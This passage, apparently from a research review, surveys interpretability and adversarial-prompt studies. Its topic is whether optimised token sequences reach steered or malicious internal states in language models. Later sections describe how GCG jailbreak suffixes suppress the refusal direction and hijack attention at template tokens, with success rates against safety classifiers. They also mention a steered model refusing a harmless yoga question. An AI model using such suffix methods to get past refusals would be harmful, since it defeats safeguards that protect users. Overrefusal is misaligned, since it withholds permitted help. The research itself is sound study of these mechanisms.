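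The result for random vectors also holds if the steering vector is a billionth of its usual length, too short to change a word of the output. It therefore applies equally to steering that transforms a model's behaviour and steering that has no effect on it. The important questions are how far the steered state is from the nearest state that a prompt can produce, and whether later layers respond to the difference. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* leaves near matches to future work, along with the theory for models with rounded weights, though its experiments gave similar results on a 4-bit Llama.

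In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the lengths of steering vectors with the sizes of the changes that text produces. They gave a Llama model a list of English words with Spanish translations, either correct or shuffled among the words, followed by a word to translate. At the chosen layer, the median difference between the states produced by the two versions had length 0.78. The steering vector that restored translation after a shuffled list had length 20.22, 26 times as long. For a Qwen model turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the corresponding difference between prompts.

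The steering vectors needed the extra length to work. For comparison, Shih and colleagues replaced the final token's state with its counterpart from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Full-sized steering had 82% of the effect of this replacement in Llama and 54% in Qwen. When they shrank the vectors to the natural size, those figures fell to about 2% and 1%. So in these two cases, effective steering pushed the state much further than the correct examples did.

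However, inserting the natural state from the correct prompt at that single layer also had almost no effect. The model evidently also used information from other positions or layers. Nearly matching a target state at one position in one layer may therefore not be enough to change behaviour, even when the target comes from a real prompt. The study covered only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical.

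These results matter most for searches that aim at steered states, as Akar's did, because such states may be far from any that text can produce. They are less of a problem for the reader's bet as originally stated, because a prompt can certainly reach the state of a malicious prompt, and the non-surjectivity theorems give no reason to doubt that other prompts come close to it.

### When the inputs can be any vectors

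The answer is very different if the inputs need not be tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that a standard transformer can produce any internal output if its input vectors can take any values. The core of the proof is short. Each half of a layer computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is normalisation and f is either attention or the MLP. To get a desired output y, one needs an x for which

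x = y − f(LN(x))

Normalisation keeps vectors within a fixed size, so f(LN(x)) has length at most some number M. The right-hand side is therefore always within M of y, and it maps any sufficiently large ball of vectors into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the required x. The same argument covers whole sequences of vectors, and the result still holds when layers are stacked. To demonstrate it, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained.

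Such inputs are soft tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks with text prompts. Replacing soft tokens with real ones can eliminate an effect, as it did in Akar's experiment on answering in German. The soft prefixes that failed to reproduce steered answers do not contradict the theorem either, because it allows every input vector to vary, whereas a prefix leaves the user's text unchanged.

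Even if the input vectors can be chosen freely, some sequences of outputs are impossible. Jiang and Haghtalab considered a model that feeds its output vector straight back in as the next input. Each layer adds only a bounded amount to what it receives, which limits how far apart two successive outputs can be, whatever the input.

### Reachable outputs

Control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a system towards a goal, suggests a less demanding question. Which outputs can a person obtain by adding tokens to some fixed text? These outputs form the *reachable set*. Soatto and colleagues analysed this set for "meaningful sentences", a class they based on text found on the internet. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Magic Word?* that this class excludes gibberish, so the earlier analysis makes no predictions about it. That analysis is therefore of little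 use for judging optimised sequences.

Bhargava and colleagues allowed any tokens. They first proved a limit on what k added tokens can do to the output of a single attention layer. That output is a weighted average, so it splits into a contribution from the fixed text and a contribution from the added tokens. Part of the fixed text's contribution may be at right angles to the desired output, and the added tokens have to cancel that part. If it is too large, they can't. In the notation of the theorem, an output is unreachable if, at any position i of the fixed text,

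‖Y⊥,ᵢ‖ > k γᵢ

where Y⊥,ᵢ is the part at right angles when the layer sees only the fixed text. The number γᵢ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest permitted size of the added vectors. The right-hand side grows in proportion to k, so longer additions leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. An output that passes this test may still be unreachable, and the theorem does not extend to a whole model.

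The team then took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and ran searches on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. For each passage, they looked for a sequence of at most ten tokens that, placed before it, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They used GCG to search for added sequences of four or more tokens.

When the target was the token that really came next, the searches succeeded more than 97% of the time in all three models. This is limited evidence of control, because the real next token is often one that the model already considers likely. When the target was any of the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest, the success rate was at least 85%. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it fell to 46% on Falcon-7B.

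Even so, a sequence of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets the searches reached, those with a low starting rank did not seem to require longer sequences. A failed search does not prove that a target is unreachable, because a better search might have succeeded.

All of these are behavioural matches, each for a single output token. They show that short strings strongly influence the next word, but not whether that influence would last for a whole answer.

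### Control through activations and through tokens

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much more control an attacker gains by changing activations instead of tokens. Fort altered the vectors of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, to make a model continue a random text with a chosen random sequence. The longest continuation that the attack could force, with a success rate of 50%, followed a simple rule:

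t_max = κa

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, and κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate for each token controlled. The value of κ was about 24 for Pythia-70M and over a hundred for Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors are four times as long.

Fort's explanation counts bits. A vector of d numbers, each stored in p bits, gives the attacker dp bits to work with. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V fixes log₂V bits of output. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to fix one bit of output, then

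κ = dp / (χ log₂V)

The measured χ was between 15 and 29 in seven of the eight models and 49 in the eighth, Phi-1. The models had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

Replacing real tokens gave far less control than changing activations. On Pythia-70M, Fort needed about eight input tokens to control each output token. This difference is expected, since a token in that model carries only 15.6 bits, compared with 8,192 bits for its vector. Per bit, tokens gave more control, with about 8 bits of input fixing one bit of output, compared with about 22 for activations. Fort finds this plausible because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

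Fort needed about twelve input tokens to force one random token half the time. Bhargava and colleagues had a similar success rate, 46% with at most ten tokens, although the models, texts and search methods were all different. Fort's search went through the positions once, choosing the best token at each, so a more thorough search might need fewer tokens.

### Counting sequences and states

The same kind of counting gives a rough limit on what a short sequence can do inside a model. If a vocabulary has about 131,000 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token carries 17 bits, so a sequence of 20 tokens carries 340 bits and there are 2³⁴⁰ such sequences.

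Suppose also that the state at one position consists of 2,048 numbers, each described only as high or low. There are then 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible patterns, but with the rest of the prompt fixed, 20 tokens can produce at most 2³⁴⁰ of them, a tiny share. Covering every pattern would take at least 2,048 ÷ 17 tokens, or 121 after rounding up. For the Qwen coding model, with its larger vocabulary and 3,584 numbers, the minimum is 209.

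Setting a single direction requires far fewer bits. Choosing one of 1,024 levels for a projection takes ten bits, which is less than one token provides. A 20-token sequence therefore has enough bits to set up to 34 independent directions to any combination of levels. A short suffix has enough bits if the "evil" instruction depends on a handful of directions, but it can't reach most targets if the instruction depends on the exact pattern of thousands of numbers.

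Covering all the targets requires enough sequences, but having enough does not guarantee coverage, because many sequences may lead to nearly the same state. In the extreme case, a model that ignored the suffix would give the same projection for all 2³⁴⁰ sequences, leaving the other 1,023 levels empty. If Fort's rate of about 8 bits of input per bit of output also applied to internal directions, which Fort did not test, setting one direction to ten-bit precision would take about five tokens, and 20 tokens could set about four directions.

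There are too few short suffixes to reach most patterns, but this shortage does not show which patterns they miss. The state a searcher wants may therefore still be reachable with a short suffix.

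## Experiments that aim text at a chosen internal feature

A counting argument shows that short sequences carry enough information to set a direction inside a model, but experiments are needed to test whether a search finds a sequence that does so. Most of these experiments test for a feature match, an idea that comes from research on images.

### From pictures to prompts

To learn what a neuron in an image classifier detects, a researcher can start with a noisy picture and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the neuron's value. If the picture fills with something like feathers, the neuron probably responds to feathers. This technique is called *feature visualisation*, or "dreaming". The usual alternative is to run the model on a large collection of real inputs and keep those that produce the highest values, but the collection may not contain the input that would raise the neuron's value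 most.

Thompson and colleagues wanted to do the same with text. Earlier attempts had optimised a continuous approximation of tokens. This failed on the language model BERT but had moderate success on smaller models. Thompson and colleagues instead used EPO, their search method that trades a feature's value against fluency. They applied it to Pythia-12B, targeting next-word predictions, single neurons and random directions in the residual stream.

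Their twelve-token prompts varied with how much fluency the search gave up. For the target prediction "dog", the most fluent prompt was about animals that startle, and the least fluent mixed the word "canine" with fragments of code.

For the neuron that responds to "for example", some of the strongest prompts combined two phrases that each activate it, such as "i.e." and "for example". Others contained misspellings such as "exmaple". At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of normal writing, the optimised prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than the 64 passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. Activations above 5 almost always came from example-related phrases, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5, so a moderately high activation was poor evidence of what the text contained. A neuron in an earlier layer responded to list numbering,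 the word "depending" and the names of components, and the team could not work out what these had in common.

The random directions are a better test of the reader's bet because nobody selected them for being easy to reach. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 at each of seven layers. They tried three ways to find text with a large projection onto each direction: testing 1,024 random strings, scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text, and running EPO. With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest values. It worked at every layer, though less well in the middle of the model. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, EPO did slightly worse than the scan of ordinary text, so its advantage came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

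The team illustrated the size of the effect with a projection 7.5 standard deviations above the average for random strings. If projections followed a bell curve, random sampling would need trillions of attempts to find one this high. Even so, such a projection leaves most of the state undetermined. After normalisation, a state in Pythia-12B is a vector of 5,120 numbers with a length of about 72. If states were spread evenly over all directions, one standard deviation would be about 1, so a state with a projection of 7.5 would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the target direction.

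### Beating the strongest natural text

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. SAE latents are supposed to be more specific, so later searches mostly targeted those. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied EPO to latents in Gemma 2 2B. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable.

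Graham and colleagues made this a standard test in ContextBench. They chose 205 latents by hand from the middle and later layers of two models, 102 from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Llama 3.1 8B. The latents differed in how often they were active, how many different words activated them, and whether they responded to one token or a whole passage. A latent might detect semicolons, German text or refusals. The team left out latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%, so the test provides little evidence about latents that are almost never active.

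A text's score was the latent's highest value at any token, divided by the latent's highest value in a set of natural examples from a large corpus. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. The lower limit excluded texts that mostly repeated one word. The upper limit was loose enough that "fluent" text could include text most readers would call garbled. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. One of Thompson and colleagues' "dog" prompts, a jumble of words and code symbols, had a perplexity of about 6,700 and would have passed if the same model had scored it.

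The team used three baselines. The first was the natural examples. For the second, the team showed GPT-4o these examples and an automatically generated description of the latent, and asked it to write a text that would activate the latent strongly. The third was GCG, which ignores fluency. The team also tested two variants of EPO. In one, a language model occasionally rewrites the text. In the other, another model periodically replaces some of the tokens that contribute least to the latent's value.

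| Method | Beat the strongest natural example | Beat standard EPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPO | 95% | – |
| EPO with rewriting | 95% | 57% |
| EPO with replacement | 97% | 60% |
| GCG | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 3% |

Each percentage is the share of latents on which the method's best qualifying text scored higher than the competitor's, by any margin. The comparison seems to exclude latents for which either method had no qualifying text. This matters most for GCG and GPT-4o, which had qualifying texts for only 80 and 75 of the 102 Gemma latents. The percentages probably describe only Gemma, because all but one match an appendix table restricted to that model's latents, and the exception differs by less than a percentage point.

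The size of the wins is less certain. In Gemma, EPO's qualifying texts scored 3.1 on average, or about three times the highest natural value if scores are divided by that value. But then no natural text should score above 1, and the same table lists one at 35. The win rates are more reliable because they depend only on which text scored higher.

In some cases, EPO did better because the natural examples gave too narrow a picture of the latent. One latent appeared to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with mentions of famous people from the past. The description of another latent misled GPT-4o, but EPO revealed that the latent mostly responded to the number 1.

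### Dropping the fluency requirement

Cardoso and colleagues compared methods on a larger set of 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, judging them only by the latent's value. Their method, ADAPT, combines beam search with token swaps. It beat GCG on 70% of latents, EPO on 79%, and BEAST, a beam search method, on 84%.

GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, whereas EPO won 92% of the time in ContextBench. Much of the difference comes from the scoring rules. ContextBench discards gibberish, which makes up most of GCG's output and includes its best results. Cardoso and colleagues included gibberish and kept the best of six independent GCG attempts, while EPO split its search among several levels of fluency. Neither study shows that either method is better in general at raising latents.

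Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones. They often succeeded on different latents, which may explain why combining the two approaches helped.

Cardoso and colleagues also examined why GCG struggles. For 50 latents, they tested many single-token swaps at points along earlier searches. Among the swaps that GCG had shortlisted, those with the best gradients were hardly more likely to help than the rest, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain because a few helped a great deal. The team then drew swaps from the model's next-token predictions, without using the gradient. Many of the swaps that helped had poor gradients, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient is therefore useful for finding an occasional large improvement, but it misses many other improvements.

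In 62% of comparisons on a set weighted towards difficult latents, starting from text the model had written gave a better result than starting from random tokens.

Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, then rated prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the natural examples). GCG's prompts received higher ratings the more strongly they activated the latent, with a correlation of 0.645. Those that activated it more strongly than any natural example nearly always had a recognisable pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly improve its ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's.

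GCG's strings mixed languages, scripts and pieces of words, but they were not entirely "random and arbitrary", because the most effective ones usually showed what the latent responded to. If a latent for malicious intent behaved the same way, the strings that activated it most might contain recognisably malicious words, which would make them closer to garbled instructions than to arbitrary sequences. However, the ratings cover only one small model, and some low-rated prompts also activated their latents.

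### Two latents at once

A malicious instruction presumably changes many latents together, so it matters whether a search can control more than one. Cardoso and colleagues tried pairs. Simply adding the two values would let the search raise one latent and ignore the other, so they used an objective that rewards balance:

L = (fᵢ^0.1 + fⱼ^0.1)^10

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the values of the two latents. If one is 10 and the other 0, L is 10. If both are 5, the sum is the same but L is 5,120.

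The search succeeded for some pairs of latents. One prompt activated both the magnet latent and a latent for Marvel superhero films, partly by placing "Stark", the surname of the character Iron Man, next to "magnet". Other successful pairs combined a latent for a broad topic with one that responds to a particular word.

Joint control failed for some pairs of latents. Two latents that each respond to a different word may be unable to reach high values at the same position, because a position holds only one token. Cardoso and colleagues do not report how many pairs they tried or how many failed, so their examples show only that joint control is sometimes possible.

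The earlier estimate that 20 tokens have enough bits to set 34 directions assumed that the directions were independent, but these failures show that latents are not always independent. It is still unknown whether some text other than a malicious instruction can produce the same combination of latents, and raising them one at a time would not answer that question.

### Directions linked to behaviour

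Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, chose targets with an obvious change in behaviour to look for, unlike the studies of magnets and semicolons. Their targets were sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong), hallucination, and a preference for short-term rewards.

For each trait, they used the standard difference between two average states as the direction v, here for examples with and without the trait. An alternative version built the direction from SAE latents. They then used EPO to find short additions to a prompt that moved the model away from the trait, by maximising

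f(t) = −⟨e(t), v⟩ / ‖e(t)‖

where e(t) is the state at the last token of the text t. Dividing by the length of the state stops the search from improving its score merely by making the whole vector longer.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The main result is a sycophancy rate of 49.90% with the discovered prompts, compared with 79.24%. The paper also reports a significant improvement on short-term rewards, but does not claim one for hallucination. The most effective prompts were often fragmented or multilingual.

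The sycophancy result suggests that aiming at an internal target can produce text that changes behaviour, but it has two weaknesses. First, the team chose among the search's many candidates by measuring behaviour on validation questions, so the internal target was not solely responsible for the result. Second, if each question offers two answers, a prompt that made the model choose at random would also give a rate of about 50%. The experiment also suppressed an unwanted trait, whereas the reader's bet is about producing one.

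*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) used GCG to search for a suffix to harmful requests that would bring the projection on the refusal direction close to zero. One version of the objective used the single layer and token position at which removing the direction had proved most effective. A global version averaged the squared projection over all layers and positions.

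Versions of this work differ on which objective is better. Kehe, Cakar and Guan's autumn 2025 student paper, *Improving GCG*, favours the single-site objective, as does the abstract of a workshop version, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*. The abstract that Cakar and colleagues published in June 2026 favours global suppression and concludes that refusal is spread through the model. The table compares the student paper's results with the final ones, all for Llama 2 7B.

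| Condition | No refusal phrase, 2025 | No refusal phrase, 2026 | Unsafe according to Llama Guard, 2026 | Unsafe according to HarmBench, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suffix | 39% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single site | 82% | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Global | 75% | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 98% | 54% | 62% |

In the final data, the global objective scores higher than the single site on two of the three measures. Its largest lead is on the least informative measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, 39% of attempts succeeded with no suffix, but Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and HarmBench, a standard test for harmful behaviour, both classified none of those replies as unsafe. The single site leads by three percentage points on HarmBench.

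These differences may be due to chance in the search. Each objective's result comes from one suffix, and repeated GCG searches can give very different results. The experiment also changed between versions. The later searches used training requests from a different dataset, and the global objective applied one layer's refusal direction at every layer instead of using each layer's own. The evidence therefore does not settle which objective is better, or whether refusal is localised or spread out.

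The gap between the suffixes and direct intervention was much larger. Removing the refusal direction from the activations produced unsafe replies 54% and 62% of the time on the two safety tests, whereas no suffix exceeded 9% on either. The searches were short, so longer searches might find better suffixes.

Kehe and colleagues also measured how far the states produced by each suffix were from the states with the refusal direction removed. No suffix brought the model closer to those states than the plain request did. Removing the direction changed the state only slightly, while the suffixes changed it much more, mostly in other ways. These measurements call for some caution because several reported cosine similarities are slightly above 1, which is impossible.

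### Imitating a fine-tuned copy

*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), by two of the researchers who developed EPO, takes its target activations from a "teacher", a copy of a chat model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. It searches for text that makes the internal activations of the "student", the original model, resemble the teacher's. Cardoso and colleagues describe the method as an extension of EPO that can also insert and delete tokens.

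FLRT does roughly the reverse of what Shankar did with BadSeek. It changes only the prompt, so that the original model behaves like the one with altered weights.

Matching activations is harder than raising a single feature because the target is a whole vector instead of one number. The teacher's activations also come from different weights, so there may be no prompt that produces them in the original model.

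### A new reading from almost the same state

All searches that target SAE latents assume that a latent's value indicates something about the model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how far a small edit could change that value without changing much else. They used a modified GCG to replace or add a single token in inputs to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

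In Gemma 2 9B, one token was often enough to switch a chosen latent on or off. The edits worked on more than 60% of the selected latents, and on about 90% when switching a latent off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest values. Li and colleagues think this is because many SAEs contain "dead" latents, which no input activates.

They also tried to make a text activate the same latents as an unrelated target text. A single token could nearly double the overlap between the two sets of active latents. But the overlap started below 30%, so many of the target's latents were still inactive even after this increase.

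Li and colleagues checked whether the edits had changed the model's own representation of the text by training *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly, without an SAE. Separate probes detected harmful requests, business news, positive sentiment and writing about the arts. After the edits, the share of texts in which a probe missed its concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several tests it didn't rise at all. The SAE's representation of a harmful request could therefore shift towards that of a harmless one while the probe still classified the request as harmful.

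The probes covered only broad topics, which a one-token edit might leave intact, so they cannot rule out other changes. SAE latents are also sensitive to harmless edits. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap with the original text's active latents by about 30%. A string might therefore activate a latent labelled "malicious" because of a weakness in the SAE, without putting the model in a malicious state.

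The neuron and latent searches used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Researchers usually stopped a successful search once the feature's value was high, without testing whether the model's answers had changed. Exceptions include Saini and colleagues' work on sycophancy and a ContextBench experiment on a model with a planted trigger, where aiming text at an internal direction also produced the planted behaviour. In both cases the evidence came from the model's answers, since a feature's value alone cannot show what the model will write.

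## Measurements inside models given sequences optimised for an output

Most searches for optimised sequences target an output, such as a reply that opens with agreement, and do not constrain the internal state. Several teams have since measured the internal states these sequences produce. Their measurements provide evidence on whether a sequence that achieves a behavioural match usually also achieves a near match or a feature match.

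### Evil twins

*Prompts have evil twins* is the closest published test of the reader's bet in its behavioural sense. The team started from a prompt in plain English and searched for an unreadable one, its "evil twin", after which the model would give the same replies with about the same probabilities. They measured the distance between the two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

d(p\* ‖ p) = E_r [ log P(r | p\*) − log P(r | p) ]

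Here p\* is the original prompt, p is the candidate, and the average runs over replies r that the model writes to p\*. The divergence is zero only if each reply is equally probable under both prompts. The team estimated it from 100 replies to the original prompt. The first term does not depend on p, so minimising the divergence means finding the prompt that makes those replies most probable. The team used GCG to search for this prompt.

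One original was "Describe the star formation process." Its twin, a jumble of word fragments that included "stars", had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same 100 replies and asked what prompt could have produced them, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical reply to the original was about 80 times less probable after the twin and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These factors cover a whole reply, and over 100 tokens they would come to about 4.5% and 18% per token.

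The main test used 100 everyday instructions and the chat model Vicuna-7B. Searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion ended closer to the original prompt than that suggestion was on 92% of prompts, counting ties as half. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens ended closer than GPT-4's suggestion on only 54%. Penalising improbable text, or limiting the vocabulary to common English tokens, made the twins look less strange but did not bring them closer to the originals.

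Some searches failed. The best twin for "I started eating healthier" still had a divergence of 17.7. Another search never improved on GPT-4's suggestion, so the "twin" was an ordinary English question. Many twins also kept words from the original or closely related ones, as expected when the search starts from a paraphrase. The twin of a question about aerating soil still contained "aerate soil". The study therefore shows that a prompt can still work after losing its grammar and most of its legibility, but not that it can work without any recognisable trace of its subject. The study did not test malicious instructions.

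The team then gave the Vicuna twins to other models and had GPT-4 rate whether each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's replies earned the top rating for 75 of the 100 twins, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. This test is looser than the divergence, because a reply can answer the question without resembling the replies to the original. A model good at guessing what a garbled request means would do well on it.

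A stricter comparison used seven Pythia models, which share their training data and differ in size. Twins carried over well from large models to small ones but poorly from small to large. Those from the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Those from the 6.9-billion-parameter model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest.

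### Which tokens matter

*Prompts have evil twins* tested whether twins that mix relevant words with seemingly irrelevant tokens work through the relevant words alone, by replacing one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown text. The replacements generally disturbed the twins more than the original prompts, so the seemingly irrelevant tokens also contributed to the twins' effect. Shuffling the tokens disturbed the twins less than the originals for Pythia and more for Mistral, with no clear difference between the two for Vicuna.

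Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found more mixed results. They searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same short continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did, and kept 208 successful cases. In 73% of these, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. They then tried 10,000 common tokens as substitutes at each remaining position. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that preserved the continuation. The average was 303 substitutes but the median was only 15, because some tokens were fillers replaceable by almost anything and others were keywords replaceable only by related words.

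Unlike the other tokens, the last one could hardly ever be deleted or replaced, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation. In ordinary text too, the last token has an outsized effect on what comes next.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A placeholder may do damage that a well-chosen substitute would not, because it is itself an unusual token. Reproducing one short continuation is also easier than preserving the probabilities of many long replies. Both studies suggest that the sequences are only partly arbitrary.

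### Unnatural languages

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made the preservation of meaning the objective. They looked for a string x from which models could reconstruct a given sentence S:

maximise over x: Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

The sums run over two models, M, and several reconstruction tasks, t, such as translating the string into natural language. Each search began with the words of S, shuffled and interspersed with exclamation marks.

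The team then placed the strings before ordinary English questions. One set of questions was about invented entities, so models could not answer from memory. The other was 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table gives average accuracy for five models that were not used in the search.

| Context before the question | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
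| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |

The search improved on the shuffled words it started from, but performance dropped substantially when Duan and colleagues barred the original words from the strings.

In the three examples that Duan and colleagues plot, the model's state after reading an optimised string was not especially close to its state after reading the natural version. The two states became much closer once the model read the question, which seems to have supplied context for combining the scattered words. Such a string may therefore have no fixed "meaning" inside the model, and they warn that an unrelated question might not produce the same convergence.

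### Similar outputs from different states

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared the internal states of twins and originals in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, plus a small model they trained on children's stories. For each open model they ran searches on 1,200 prompts and kept the twins with a divergence of 10 or less. This left between 532 and 1,156 twins per model, more than half in all but one. The cut-off is generous, since several of GPT-4's plain-English suggestions in the earlier study also scored below 10.

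Where the team knew the training data, twins used rarer tokens than the originals. The team suggests this may be because rare tokens are poorly trained and so give the search a stronger signal.

They next trained simple classifiers to tell twins from originals using a few of the numbers in the state at the last token, and these were highly accurate. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts, as expected. They also did badly at separating natural prompts from random ones, which is more puzzling because random prompts look at least as foreign as twins do. The twins' states are evidently distinctive, but the difference may not be a general sign of strange text. Some of it could come from twins and originals ending in different tokens.

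To test whether the twins depended on those distinctive numbers, Melamed and colleagues zeroed the ones that best separated twins from originals and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. They expected this to disrupt the twins more than the originals. Zeroing these numbers was more disruptive than zeroing numbers at random, but in most layers it affected twins and originals about equally, so a feature can identify an optimised prompt without being what makes it work.

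The team also used the model's final output step to convert the last token's state at every layer into next-token probabilities, and compared these predictions within each pair. In instruction-tuned models, the two predictions started out similar, diverged through the middle layers, and converged again in the last few. In models without instruction tuning, they tended to differ from the start and also to converge late.

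This is some of the best evidence on whether matching behaviour implies nearly matching internal states, and it suggests otherwise. The model reaches similar predictions through different intermediate states. However, the final output step used in the measurement was trained only on final states, so it may give misleading readings of earlier ones. In particular, similarity between early readings could mean that both are equally uninformative.

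### The refusal direction

Twins reproduce ordinary behaviour, whereas some optimised suffixes get a chat model to answer harmful requests. For these suffixes, the obvious thing to measure is refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already located refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then took the difference between the two average states at every layer and every template token between the instruction and the reply. From these candidate directions, they chose the one that best stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible. Removing it at every layer and position made the models answer many requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless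 requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues chose the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, as it might represent harm or danger instead. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) describes refusal as only partly due to a single direction. In its tests on small models, removing the direction found with English requests undid at most 2% of refusals when the requests were in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols.

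Arditi and colleagues also examined one optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with this suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the state aligned strongly with the refusal direction when there was no suffix or a random one. With the optimised suffix, the alignment fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction contributed far less, because they attended to the suffix instead of the harmful instruction.

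On this measure, the suffix makes a harmful request look like a harmless one. It seems to remove an obstacle to the instruction the user has already typed. It does not seem to write an "evil" instruction into the model's state, which is what the reader of Shankar's post had imagined. Without the user's instruction, there is no reason to expect the suffix to produce anything malicious.

The finding also bears on the worry that such a string would impair the model's judgement of its prompt. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) had found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, a result that Arditi and colleagues contrast with their own. Both findings can be right if harmfulness and refusal are separate, as Zhao and colleagues concluded, and a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. But Arditi and colleagues studied one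 suffix on one small model, which is too little evidence to settle the matter.

### From the suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined far more suffixes. They made 1,200 with GCG for Gemma 2 2B, optimising each against one harmful request, and paired them with 741 requests. They defined a suffix's *universality* as the share of these requests on which it worked.

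Information from a suffix can reach the reply by two routes. The reply's tokens can attend to the suffix directly, or they can attend to the template tokens, which take up information from the suffix before the reply begins. The team blocked each route in 1,000 successful attacks. Blocking the template route made almost every attack fail, whereas blocking the direct route did so only occasionally. Blocking the template route still stopped most attacks when the team supplied the reply's agreeable opening words themselves, so the loss of those words does not fully explain the failures.

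They also tried the reverse, copying the output of the attention step at the template tokens in every layer of a successful attack and inserting it into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. For these suffixes, the states at a handful of positions account for most of the effect. A suffix only has to produce suitable states just before the reply, rather than reproduce a malicious prompt's states throughout the text.

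To measure how far a suffix controls those positions, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the output of attention is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. Let Y be the total output at the last template token in some layer, and Y_S the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's *dominance* is

D_S = ⟨Y_S, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

which is the share of the total that the suffix supplies along the total's own direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest accounts for 0.25. The shares always add up to 1, though one of them can be negative if it points against the total.

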